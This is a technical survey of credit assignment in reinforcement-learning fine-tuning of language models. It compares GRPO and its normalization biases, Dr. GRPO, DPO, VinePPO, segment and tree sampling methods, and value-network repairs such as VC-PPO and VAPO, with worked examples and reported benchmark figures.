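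A small group also estimates the prompt's value imprecisely. If the policy succeeds 40% of the time, the advantages have a variance of 0.24 when the baseline is exactly 0.4. With RLOO and a group of K responses, the variance is 0.24 × K/(K−1). This is 0.32 for a group of four, a third higher than with the exact baseline, and 0.256 for a group of sixteen.

### What dividing by the standard deviation distorts

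Unlike the factor $(K-1)/K$, the standard deviation differs between prompts. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it multiplies a prompt's expected update by 2 when $p$ is 0.5, by 3.3 when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9, and by 10 when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard prompts gain weight relative to the rest.

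Integrating the weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ over $p$ gives $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which training now maximizes for each prompt instead of the success rate $p$. This curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so raising a success rate from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the objective about 1.9 times as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.55.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that dividing by the standard deviation gives easy and hard prompts larger advantages than prompts the model gets right about half the time. This is true only of the rarer outcome. If one response in eight succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65 and each failure −0.38. If four succeed, the advantages are 1 and −1. The mean squared advantage is 1 in both groups. Without the division, it would be 0.11 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, so the first group would have less influence.

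Small groups also limit the distortion. In a group of eight with both successes and failures, the division multiplies the advantages by at least 2 and at most 3.02. In training with groups of this size, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured an average multiplier of 2.84 for the hardest prompts and 2.43 for easy ones, a difference of 17%.

Graded rewards can make the problem worse. Suppose a reward model gives four responses scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50. GRPO's advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58, the same as for one correct answer and three wrong ones. If the 0.01 difference is only noise in the reward model, the policy still gets a full-sized update. With Dr. GRPO, the largest advantage would be 0.0075.

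Normalization is useful because reward models score on an arbitrary scale, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the update independent of that scale. But the standard deviation doesn't have to come from a single prompt's responses. Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning programs usually compute it over a whole batch, so all prompts in the batch share the same divisor.

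### Dividing by the length of the response

The usual form of GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens of each response. Each token of a failed response with an advantage of −0.58 then gets a weight of −0.0058 if the response has 100 tokens and −0.00058 if it has 1,000. This penalizes long failures less per token than short ones, so the policy drifts towards longer wrong answers. It also reinforces short correct answers more per token than long ones.

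Liu and colleagues argue that the averaging may cause some of the growth in response length during this kind of training, which researchers often take as a sign of deeper reasoning. They found the same averaging in several popular open-source implementations of PPO, some older than GRPO, so removing the value network didn't cause the problem.

Dr. GRPO drops both divisions. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it stopped wrong answers from getting steadily longer and kept GRPO's accuracy. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model for 27 hours on eight A100 processors, and the model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024.

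*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, however, compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on models that search for information and found no clear improvement from removing the two divisions. The paper also found that RLOO did better than GRPO, and attributes this mainly to training on responses from the current policy instead of a slightly older one. It doesn't establish why the divisions mattered so little, but suggests that the optimizer may play a part.

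### The same credit for every step

A group's average reward estimates the value of the prompt but not of any later prefix. In the problem of summing 1 to 346, the average reward of a large group would be about 0.4, so every step of a correct solution gets the same advantage, 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

| Step | True advantage | Reward minus true value | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Writes out the sum | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
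| 2. Pairs the numbers | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3. Counts the pairs | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 4. Multiplies | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

If the policy makes a mistake in the final multiplication, every step gets an advantage of −0.4, including the pairing step. Over many responses, the pairing step still averages its true advantage of 0.5, so the group baseline introduces no bias here, but the later steps get noisier updates than they need. After the pairing step, the reward has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.09, but its mean squared distance from the group baseline of 0.4 is 0.34, almost four times the variance.

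Only a value network whose estimate rises after the pairing step could remove this extra noise. The network in *Hista and Numca* nearly reproduced the group average, so using that average instead would have lost almost nothing.

### The costs of sampling in groups

Generating responses takes up much of the computation in RL finetuning, and group-based methods generate several responses to each prompt. For a fixed number of responses, a larger group therefore means fewer prompts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on batches of 512 responses with 16 responses per question, so each batch covered only 32 questions, whereas PPO could have used 512 different ones.

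Another drawback is that the policy learns nothing from a group of responses whose rewards are all equal, because every advantage is then 0. If each response to a prompt has a 90% chance of succeeding, the chance that all eight in a group succeed or all eight fail is 0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸, or 43%.

| Success rate | Group of 4 | Group of 8 | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
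| 10% or 90% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 1% or 99% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% |

These groups waste the computation used to generate their responses, but they don't bias the update, since the RLOO formula is unbiased with the zeros included. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* found that easy prompts contributed to an update 5.26 times on average over a run, and the hardest prompts only 2.14 times. This hurt the hard prompts much more than any effect of the standard deviation.

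A value network can still provide a signal in these cases. Suppose all eight attempts at the summing problem fail, but three of them use the pairing idea before an arithmetic mistake. With accurate values and λ = 0, the pairing step in those three responses would get an advantage of 0.5, and the mistake would get most of the negative advantage. The group baseline gives every token in all eight responses an advantage of 0. Exact ties are rare when a reward model replaces the checker, so this loss of signal mainly affects tasks with right and wrong answers.

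The program also can't compute any advantage in a group until the last response is finished. If one response in twenty is extremely long, 56% of groups of sixteen contain at least one. PPO has the same delay when all processors wait for the whole batch, but not in asynchronous training, where some processors generate text while others update the policy. Without a value network, finished responses have to wait for the rest of their group, and the policy may have changed several times before they are used. Venkatraman and colleagues give this as a reason to reconsider value networks, which can work with a single response per prompt.

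### Why DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 went without

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) made GRPO widely known. The paper's R1-Zero model was trained from a large pretrained model using only GRPO and rule-based rewards for correct answers and the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its responses grew to thousands of tokens. This shows that training without a value network can work at large scale, though it doesn't show how well PPO would have done on the same model.

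According to the paper's supplement, DeepSeek's researchers made this choice partly because a value network needs memory and computation. They also considered the network's task inherently difficult when the only reward comes at the end. Long reasoning makes the task harder because the policy may later revise or contradict what it has written, so an early passage gives little indication of the final result.

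That last point supports a group baseline more directly than the paper states. If early text hardly affects the outcome, the true value of an early prefix is close to the value of the prompt, which the group average estimates. Even a perfect value network would then add little until late in the response.

The researchers also objected that PPO subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token. The penalties add up over a response, which may discourage long reasoning. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead. A PPO implementation can do the same, as Kazemnejad and colleagues' did, so this objection isn't an argument against value networks.

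The supplement reports a direct comparison on the MATH task using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are used for each token. With λ = 0.95, the usual default, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. With λ = 1, it did almost as well. The supplement concludes that PPO can be comparable after tuning, but that it needs more resources because of the tuning and the second network.

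The effect of λ agrees with Ahmadian and colleagues' result on short dialogues, and with the bias that bootstrapping from wrong predictions should cause. Many comparisons unfavourable to PPO may therefore reflect the choice of λ = 0.95 more than a weakness of value networks. This test covered one fairly small model and one task. Later comparisons gave value networks a fairer test by varying the batch size or first fixing the value network's training.

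The Chinese company Moonshot AI also trained Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model released in the same month as R1, without a value network. Its technical report made a different argument, that accurate values could be harmful. Suppose the policy miscounts the pairs, which lowers its chance of success from 0.9 to 0.1, then notices the error and corrects it. An accurate value network would give the miscount an advantage of −0.8 and the correction +0.8. The Kimi team wanted the policy to learn from trial and error, and worried that penalizing the mistake would discourage exploration. If only the final answer counts and it is correct, both the mistake and the correction get positive credit.

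The argument holds for that one response but fails on average. When the miscount lowers the chance of success to 0.1, nine in ten responses that contain it fail, and a group baseline penalizes it in all nine. Both methods estimate the same policy gradient, which makes the miscount less likely and the correction more likely. An accurate value network makes the estimate less noisy. Developers who want to encourage exploration for its own sake have to change the reward or the sampling.

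### Dropping online reinforcement learning altogether

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does away with the sampling as well as the value network. It trains on a fixed set of response pairs in which people preferred one response, $y_+$, to the other, $y_-$. The formula that Ziegler and colleagues gave for the best policy under a KL penalty can be turned around, so that the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the loss for training a reward model, where the prompt's term cancels:

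$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right).$$

Minimizing the DPO loss trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model. In Ahmadian and colleagues' tests, DPO won 61.9% of comparisons on the Llama dialogue task, compared with 32.0% for PPO, but it was behind RLOO on all three tasks. DPO's weakness is that the policy never gets feedback on its own responses. In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to show less social bias. They found that a variant of DPO improved smoothly but levelled off early, while GRPO did best on every benchmark. The test was small, and GRPO had the advantage of four responses per prompt.

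### Which repairs are available in 2026

Most developers get their algorithms from shared software. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) traced which methods seven open-source training frameworks included by October 2026. Six of the frameworks included Dr. GRPO, and five included REINFORCE++, another method designed to avoid the extra computation a value network requires.

Six also include dynamic sampling, which comes from a 2025 set of changes to GRPO called DAPO. The program discards groups whose rewards all agree and samples more prompts until the batch is full. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing, so this doesn't favour some of the remaining prompts over others, but the computation spent on them is still wasted. With groups of eight, the program has to sample about 1.8 groups for each one it can use when the success rate is 90%, and about 13 when it is 99%.

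DAPO also averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch instead of within each response, so a token in a long wrong answer counts as much as one in a short wrong answer. Five of the seven frameworks offer this, and one of them, TRL, uses it by default. None of the seven uses Dr. GRPO or dynamic sampling by default. Pan's survey covers what the software contains, so it doesn't show how many developers turn these options on.

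All these methods still give every token in a response the same advantage. Distinguishing the pairing step from the routine steps around it requires an estimate of the value partway through the response.

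## Can values be sampled instead of learned?

VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al.) estimates the value of a partial response by having the policy finish it several times. It drops PPO's value network and keeps the rest of the algorithm, including the clipped update.

### How VinePPO works

The state of a language model is only text, so a program can return to any earlier point in a response by feeding the prefix back to the model. In each iteration of VinePPO, the policy writes ordinary training responses, and the program splits them into steps. From the prefix at the start of each step, the policy then samples $K$ fresh continuations. Their average reward is the value estimate:

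$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k .$$

A step that leads from prefix $s$ to prefix $s'$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A = r + \hat V(s') - \hat V(s),$$

where $r$ is zero except at the last step, and the value after the last step is zero. In the problem of summing 1 to 346, suppose that four of nine continuations succeed from the prefix before the pairing step and eight of nine from the prefix after it. The pairing step then gets an advantage of 8/9 − 4/9, or 0.44, close to the true 0.5. The program uses the continuations only to estimate values and doesn't train the policy on them, because it has no step-by-step advantages for their text.

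In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find $g(4)$ given $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$. The policy should have solved $f(x) = 4$, but it substituted $x = 4$. That step got an advantage of −0.6, and every later step got 0 because the policy never recovered.

The idea comes from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced PPO's predecessor. Its "vine" procedure runs the policy to collect a few long trajectories, picks states along them, tries several actions from each state and simulates what follows. This gives much less noisy advantage estimates than single trajectories do, but it needs far more simulation and a simulator that can restart from any state. Both methods worked on the paper's simulated walking tasks. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that text generation always allows such restarts, while few other reinforcement learning environments do.

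### Why is the update unbiased?

The advantage formula is the same as PPO's bootstrapped estimate with λ = 0, which is biased when a value network makes errors. Sampling avoids this bias because its errors are different each time and average out. The expected average return of the fresh continuations from the prefix $s'$ is exactly $V^{\pi}(s')$, so the first two terms of the formula are right on average. The last term, $\hat V(s)$, comes from continuations that don't depend on the step the policy took in the training response, so it is a valid baseline and its errors don't bias the gradient. This holds for any $K$, so even one continuation per prefix gives an unbiased policy gradient.

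We can treat a step as a single action, as RLOO treats a whole response, and give all its tokens the same advantage. This requires only that the program decide where each step ends from the text up to that point. If it chose the boundaries by looking at how the response turned out, the value estimates at the ends of steps would be biased. Sharing the advantage loses any distinction between tokens in the same step, but it needs far fewer continuations than estimating a value at every token.

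### How noisy are nine continuations?

Kazemnejad and colleagues normally used $K = 9$. A reward of 0 or 1 with mean $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$, so the average of nine such rewards has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/9}$. At $p = 0.5$ this is 0.17. An advantage estimate is the difference between two of these averages, which raises the standard deviation to 0.24. Most steps change the chance of success by much less than that, so a single advantage estimate often has the wrong sign.

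Sampled values can still improve training because an advantage computed from the observed reward is even noisier. With λ = 1, even a perfect value network leaves the advantage dependent on a single observed reward, whose standard deviation is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$. For a step that barely changes the value, the variance of the advantage is $2p(1-p)/K$ with values sampled from $K$ continuations each and $p(1-p)$ with the observed reward, so nine continuations reduce the variance by a factor of 4.5. Two continuations would give no reduction, and one would double the variance.

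The table gives the standard deviation of each step's advantage in the correct solution to the summing problem.

| Step | True advantage | Noise with nine continuations | Noise with the observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Writes out the sum | 0 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| 2. Pairs the numbers | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 3. Counts the pairs | 0 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 4. Multiplies | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |

The important step stands out because its advantage is more than twice the noise. But if a step has a true advantage of 0.05 at a value near 0.5, the policy has to take it about 22 times before averaging reduces the noise to the size of the advantage. With the observed reward, the policy would have to take it 100 times.

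The noise also shrinks as a value approaches 0 or 1. If the policy always succeeds from the states before and after a step, the estimated advantage is exactly 0. VinePPO leaves such steps out of the loss, so it doesn't change the probabilities of tokens that had no effect on the outcome.

### Does it train better models?

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH and GSM8K, after finetuning each model on the relevant dataset's written solutions. They compared VinePPO with PPO, GRPO, RLOO, a version of DPO, and RestEM, which repeatedly finetunes the model on its own correct responses. They used the same number of training responses for every method, and reused the settings tuned for PPO in VinePPO.

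VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, with a larger lead on MATH, the harder one. The tuned PPO used λ = 1, where value errors don't bias the policy gradient. VinePPO's lead must therefore come mainly from less noisy updates, even though the paper emphasizes the value network's biased predictions.

The extra sampling made each iteration slower. The times below are averages on MATH.

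| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, seconds per iteration | 80 | 312 |
| VinePPO, seconds per iteration | 380 | 583 |
| Reduction in iterations to reach PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in time to reach PPO's best accuracy | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

These figures agree for the larger model. For the smaller one, needing one-ninth as many iterations, each taking 4.75 times as long, would make training only 1.9 times faster. The time per iteration is averaged over the whole run, so earlier iterations may have been faster. With the 7B model on GSM8K, where responses are short, VinePPO was even faster per iteration than PPO, which has to train a second network.

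PPO could also have used the extra time to train on more responses. Doubling the batch halves the variance of its update. For the 7B model, PPO could train on a batch about 1.9 times as large in the time VinePPO takes for one iteration. That would cut the variance by a factor of about 1.9, compared with 4.5 for nine continuations. For the 1.1B model, this rough calculation gives about the same reduction for both options. But PPO's value network was far from perfect, which makes its updates noisier than the calculation assumes. The paper doesn't compare VinePPO with PPO on larger batches, which would show directly which option works better.

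With the 1.1B model, accuracy rose as the number of continuations $K$ increased from 1 to 3 to 9. Larger values of $K$ made each iteration slower but reduced the total time needed to reach a given accuracy.

VinePPO also generalized better. At the same training accuracy, the model trained with VinePPO did better on the test problems than models trained with other methods, and RestEM began to overfit near the end of training. Kazemnejad and colleagues consider this important because hard problems with checkable answers are scarce, and the policy learns little more from a problem once it can solve it. They attribute the improvement to more accurate credit assignment. A plausible mechanism is that rewarding every token in a correct response also reinforces wording that had nothing to do with its success, which helps the policy memorize that response but doesn't help it solve new problems.

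### The cost of long reasoning

If VinePPO samples $K$ continuations from the start of each step, and they are as long as the text they replace, a response of $L$ tokens with $n$ equal steps requires about $K L (n+1)/2$ extra tokens. With $K = 9$, a 1,000-token solution with eight steps requires about 40,000. A 10,000-token solution with 80 steps requires about 3.6 million, which is 90 times as many for a response ten times as long. Fast text-generation software makes 40,000 extra tokens per response manageable, but 3.6 million are hard to generate for every response in a batch.

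Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, judged VinePPO impractical for long reasoning and proposed two ways to reduce the sampling. Their method for short solutions, SPO-chain, estimates values at fewer points and chooses those points by how certain the policy was of each token. If the policy gives token $a$ probability $\pi(a)$, then the value before the token is an average over $a$ and its alternatives, so

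$$V(s_a) - V(s) = (1 - \pi(a))\,\big(V(s_a) - V_{\text{other}}\big),$$

where $s_a$ is the prefix with $a$ added and $V_{\text{other}}$ is the average value after the alternatives. With rewards between 0 and 1, a token that had a probability of 0.9 can't change the value by more than 0.1. SPO-chain therefore counts only tokens with a probability below 0.9, which the paper calls cutpoints, and ends a segment after every five of them.

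In one example, the policy has to multiply 24 maple trees by $300 but writes 600 × 300. The error starts at the digit 6, which was a cutpoint, a token where the policy was uncertain.

Guo and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K with nine continuations per segment. SPO-chain was 6 to 12 percentage points more accurate than PPO and GRPO. It also beat VinePPO with less sampling time. Segments of two cutpoints did only slightly better than segments of five, but segments of 100 did much worse. On MATH with the 7B model, SPO-chain used far fewer segments than VinePPO and did about as well.

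Much of the lead over GRPO has another source, however. SPO-chain also leaves every token with a probability of 0.9 or more out of the policy update. Guo and colleagues tested this mask separately:

| Method | All tokens | Only uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO-chain | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The mask alone raises GRPO's accuracy by 7.9 points without any information about which segment mattered. When both methods use the mask, the benefit of sampled values falls from 9.3 points to 3.1. The mask also biases the update, because a baseline's effect averages to zero only if every token the policy might have chosen at that point can take part in the update. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mask works partly by reducing overfitting. In their GRPO runs, accuracy on the training problems kept rising while the responses became less varied and validation accuracy levelled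 off.

### Sampling in trees

VinePPO and SPO-chain discard their continuations after averaging the rewards. For long reasoning, Guo and colleagues proposed SPO-tree, which also trains on the continuations. The policy writes six openings to a solution, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of the resulting 36 partial solutions in six ways, giving 216 complete responses. The value of a partial solution is the average reward of the complete responses that begin with it.

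Each segment's advantage is its value minus the average value of its siblings, the other segments that continue the same text. Since the value of the shared prefix is the average over all its continuations, this is the same difference between neighbouring values as in VinePPO. The tree contains 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 segments, while 216 separate responses of three segments each would contain 648. If segments are equally long at all three levels, the tree therefore takes 60% fewer tokens to generate.

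The opening segments get the most accurate values, because 36 responses continue from each. A final segment has only its own reward, so at that level the method is the same as using a group baseline with six responses. Having the most accurate values early suits solutions whose outcome is uncertain at first and becomes clearer later. But if a long final segment contains a mistake, the method penalizes the whole segment, including the correct text.

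Training on so many responses to one question can also cause overfitting. Guo and colleagues therefore spread each question's responses over eight iterations, so the policy trains partly on responses generated by older versions of itself.

The SPO-tree experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that already wrote long chains of reasoning. The token limit during training was 2,000 at first and then 4,000. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems with different token limits at test time.

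| Limit at test time | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO-tree's lead nearly disappears when the model has enough tokens to finish its answer. The model trained with SPO-tree mainly learned to reach the answer in fewer tokens, which is useful but different from solving harder problems. Only SPO-tree used the mask on confident tokens in this comparison, so we can't tell from the table how much the tree itself contributed.

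Other tree methods differ mainly in how they turn values into advantages. *TreeRL* (2025) sums two differences, a segment's value minus its parent's and the segment's value minus the prompt's. In the summing problem, the step of counting the pairs would get 0 from the first difference and 0.5 from the second, although it contributed nothing. The prompt's value is a valid baseline, so the second difference adds no bias when the values are accurate, but it brings back some of the noise that the tree was meant to remove. *d-TreeRPO* (2025) applies the same bottom-up averaging to diffusion language models, which produce text by repeatedly refining a whole passage. With $B$ samples at each of $H$ stages, it needs $B^H$ complete responses, so the compute required grows quickly with the tree's depth.

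### Trees without a signal

If all the responses in a tree succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero, as in an ordinary group. Singh, Dahiya and Goyal (2026), in *CATPO*, tried to reduce this waste in TreeRPO, an earlier method that also compares siblings. They gave each tree a score:

$$F = p(1-p)(1-\rho^2).$$

Here $p$ is the share of the tree's responses that succeed, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the log-probability the policy gave each segment and the segment's average reward. A tree scores high if its outcomes are mixed and the policy doesn't already favour the segments that earn more reward. Trees with higher scores get more weight in the update.

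When nearly all the responses in a tree fail, the program finds the earliest point from which every continuation fails. The policy then critiques the partial solution and uses the critique to write four new continuations, which the program adds to the tree. In a separate test, this improved the scores of 88.1% of the failed trees.

Singh and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model with responses of up to 1,152 tokens. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks was 37.5% with CATPO, 35.6% with TreeRPO and 32.7% with GRPO. The tree methods could sample up to 512 responses per question, while GRPO sampled eight, so much of their lead over GRPO may come from extra sampling.

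The smaller gain over TreeRPO is also hard to interpret. TreeRPO divides advantages by $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average reward among siblings, which favors very easy and very hard questions even more than GRPO's division does. For the first segments in a tree, $\mu$ equals $p$, so CATPO's score cancels this factor, and some of the gain may come from undoing TreeRPO's normalization. The added continuations can also raise the estimated value above what the policy would achieve without a critique. If eight attempts fail and two of four new ones written with a critique succeed, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.17. Singh and colleagues didn't train a model with only one of the two changes, so we can't tell which one helped.

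### Values and process rewards

Work on step-by-step feedback often uses process reward models, which are separate networks that score individual steps. As Singh and colleagues describe, the first ones learned from human labels of each step's correctness, and later ones from sampled continuations. A process reward measures how good a step is by some standard, while a value is how likely the current policy is to succeed from that point. Writing out the sum is correct, so it would get a good process reward, but its advantage is 0. A miscount that the policy almost always corrects is wrong, but it barely lowers the value. Process rewards also add to the total that training maximizes, so a policy could learn to write many correct but useless steps, whereas values only affect how credit for the final reward is divided among the steps. The distinction is less clear when a process reward model learns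 from sampled continuations, because it then predicts the value under the policy that wrote them, which may differ from the policy being trained.

### Environments that can't be rewound

Sampling values is harder for agents, language models that act through tools such as search engines or a computer's command line. Feeding the text back to the model restores what it has read and written, but doesn't undo changes to files or emails it has sent. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* had already noted this limit for physical robots, which can train on single trajectories but can't return to an arbitrary state.

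Branching still works when the tools only look things up, or when the program can save a copy of the environment at each step. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds trees in which each node is a complete agent step instead of a fixed number of tokens. Because branches share their earlier steps, the agent generates fewer tokens and makes fewer tool calls than it would in separate runs. In tests on 11 datasets, the paper reports better results than with separate runs. Where branching is impossible, a step-level value has to be predicted. A value network can learn to do this from completed runs, without rewinding the environment. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026), for example, also treats a reasoning step as one action, but it defines a value function over steps instead of estimating each value by restarting the policy.

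## Can the value network's training be repaired?

Training the value network better would avoid the main drawbacks of sampled values, which require extra continuations and an environment that the program can rewind. Since March 2025, several groups have changed the network's starting point, targets, output range or size. Most changed other parts of PPO at the same time, so a large gain in the policy's accuracy doesn't always mean that the value network improved.

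### Training the value network first

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance traced PPO's failure on long reasoning to a value network that starts as a copy of a reward model and to a final reward that fades when λ is below 1. Their remedy is Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). Before the policy starts learning, VC-PPO samples responses from the frozen starting policy and trains the value network on their rewards. Once the network's loss levels off, VC-PPO saves the network as the starting point for all later runs.

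During PPO, the value network continues to train on observed rewards, with λ = 1 for its targets, while the policy's advantages use a smaller λ. Yuan and colleagues argue that noise does less harm to the value network's regression than to the policy gradient, so the value network can train on observed rewards while the policy benefits from less noisy estimates.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5 32B, after finetuning it on a few dozen examples of the required format. The training problems were mostly mathematical. The table shows accuracy on AIME with a context of about 8,000 tokens.

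| Method | λ for the value targets | λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no value pretraining | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |
| GRPO | no value network | | 35.8% |

Yuan and colleagues also report 29.4% accuracy for a run "without" the separate λs. Its AIME and GPQA scores match the run with λ = 1 for the policy, so it probably used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, pretraining and λ = 1 together raised accuracy from 5.6% to 29.4%, and lowering only the policy's λ added 12.5 points. They list no run that leaves out only the pretraining.

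Since training succeeded with λ = 0.95, the value network had probably learned something about the reasoning itself, not only how hard each prompt was. With that setting, the observed reward has a weight of less than 1% for any token more than about 90 tokens from the end, so nearly everything the policy learned about its earlier reasoning came from changes in the network's predictions. If those predictions had depended only on the prompt's difficulty, the advantages of those earlier tokens would have been about zero.

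With λ = 1, where the value network serves only as a baseline, VC-PPO did worse than GRPO. Its lead over GRPO in these tests therefore depended on bootstrapping.

With a context of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9%. In 32 attempts at each of the exam's 30 problems, VC-PPO solved 22 problems at least once and GRPO solved 21, so VC-PPO mostly made the policy more reliable on problems that both models could sometimes solve. VC-PPO scored slightly lower than GRPO on graduate-level science questions from GPQA (48.8% against 49.4%) and about the same on programming problems from Codeforces (12.8% against 12.6%).

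The amount of value pretraining mattered too. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy on AIME was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. The gain from 50 to 100 steps suggests that the network has to learn more than the scale of the rewards.

### Adjusting λ to the length of the response

A fixed λ of 0.95 looks about 20 tokens ahead, whether the response has 200 tokens or 20,000. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, extended VC-PPO a month later by making the policy's λ depend on the length $L$ of the response:

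$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L} .$$

The weights in GAE add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is a rough measure of how many tokens the estimate looks ahead. With this formula it equals $\alpha L$, a fixed share of the response. The weight of the final reward at the first token is then also nearly the same for every length:

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}\right)^{L-1} \approx e^{-1/\alpha} .$$

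This follows from $\log(1-x) \approx -x$ for small $x$, which makes the logarithm of the left side about $-(L-1)/(\alpha L)$, or $-1/\alpha$ for a long response.

| Response length | λ fixed at 0.99 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 37% | under 0.000001% | 8% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.004% | under 0.000001% | 8% |
| 10,000 tokens | practically 0 | under 0.000001% | 8% |

Yue and colleagues used α = 0.05, which gives the final reward a weight of about two billionths at the first token. Their formula therefore doesn't bring the final reward back to the early tokens, although they introduced it because that reward was fading. It does make the estimate cover more tokens. In a response of 8,000 tokens, λ is 0.9975 and the estimate covers about 400 tokens instead of 20.

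A larger λ helps if the value network's prediction rises only some time after a good step. Suppose the policy first writes about pairing the numbers in the middle of an 8,000-token response, but the prediction rises only 50 tokens later, when the policy writes down the number of pairs. With λ = 0.95, only 8% of the rise reaches the token where the idea appeared. With λ = 0.9975, 88% does. For responses under 400 tokens, however, the formula gives a λ below 0.95, so even less of a delayed rise reaches the earlier token.

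VAPO keeps VC-PPO's pretraining and separate λs, and adds four changes that don't concern the value network. It raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, so unlikely tokens can gain more probability in one iteration. It averages the loss over all tokens in a batch. It also trains the policy to imitate its own correct responses, and it samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts instead of one response to each of 8,192.

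Starting again from Qwen2.5 32B, Yue and colleagues removed each change in turn and measured accuracy on AIME 2024:

| Method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without several responses per prompt | 55 |
| Without imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Without averaging over all tokens | 53 |
| Without the higher clipping limit | 46 |
| Without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| Without separate λs | 33 |
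| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| PPO | 5 |
| DAPO, no value network | 50 |

Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60 or 61, so chance variation between runs can't explain most of these differences. Removing the three changes to the value network and its use caused the largest drops. But the seven drops add up to 123 points, while the full method improves on PPO by only 55. The changes therefore depend on each other, and the drop from removing one doesn't measure what it would contribute alone.

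The value network may account for only about four points of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO. DAPO already had the higher clipping limit, the averaging over tokens and several responses per prompt, but it had no imitation loss, and VAPO scored 54 without that loss. This estimate is uncertain because DAPO also resamples prompts whose responses all get the same reward, and Yue and colleagues don't list this among their changes.

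In their theoretical critique from May 2025, Shao and colleagues question whether the length formula is optimal or only a well-tuned rule of thumb, and warn that results may be sensitive to α. They also ask whether the seven changes could interact badly on other tasks, and whether imitating the first correct solutions could stop the policy from finding better ones. They leave these questions open and offer no experiments or proofs. A later method uses α = 0.4, which makes the estimate's horizon eight times as long and gives good reason to doubt that 0.05 is generally best.

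### Plain PPO with λ = 1

In the same spring, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* that PPO needed none of these additions. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, gave a reward of 1 or 0, removed the KL penalty and set λ to 1. Their value network began as a copy of the pretrained language model with a randomly initialized scalar head.

Hu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for the model DeepSeek trained from the same base with its R1-Zero method. Their model was also ahead by 0.6 points on MATH and 0.5 on GPQA, so the two were about equal. Hu and colleagues say they needed only a tenth as many training steps, but each of their steps used 8,192 responses. If DeepSeek used 512 responses per step for this model, as it did for R1-Zero, Hu and colleagues' training would have required 1.6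 times as many responses as DeepSeek's.

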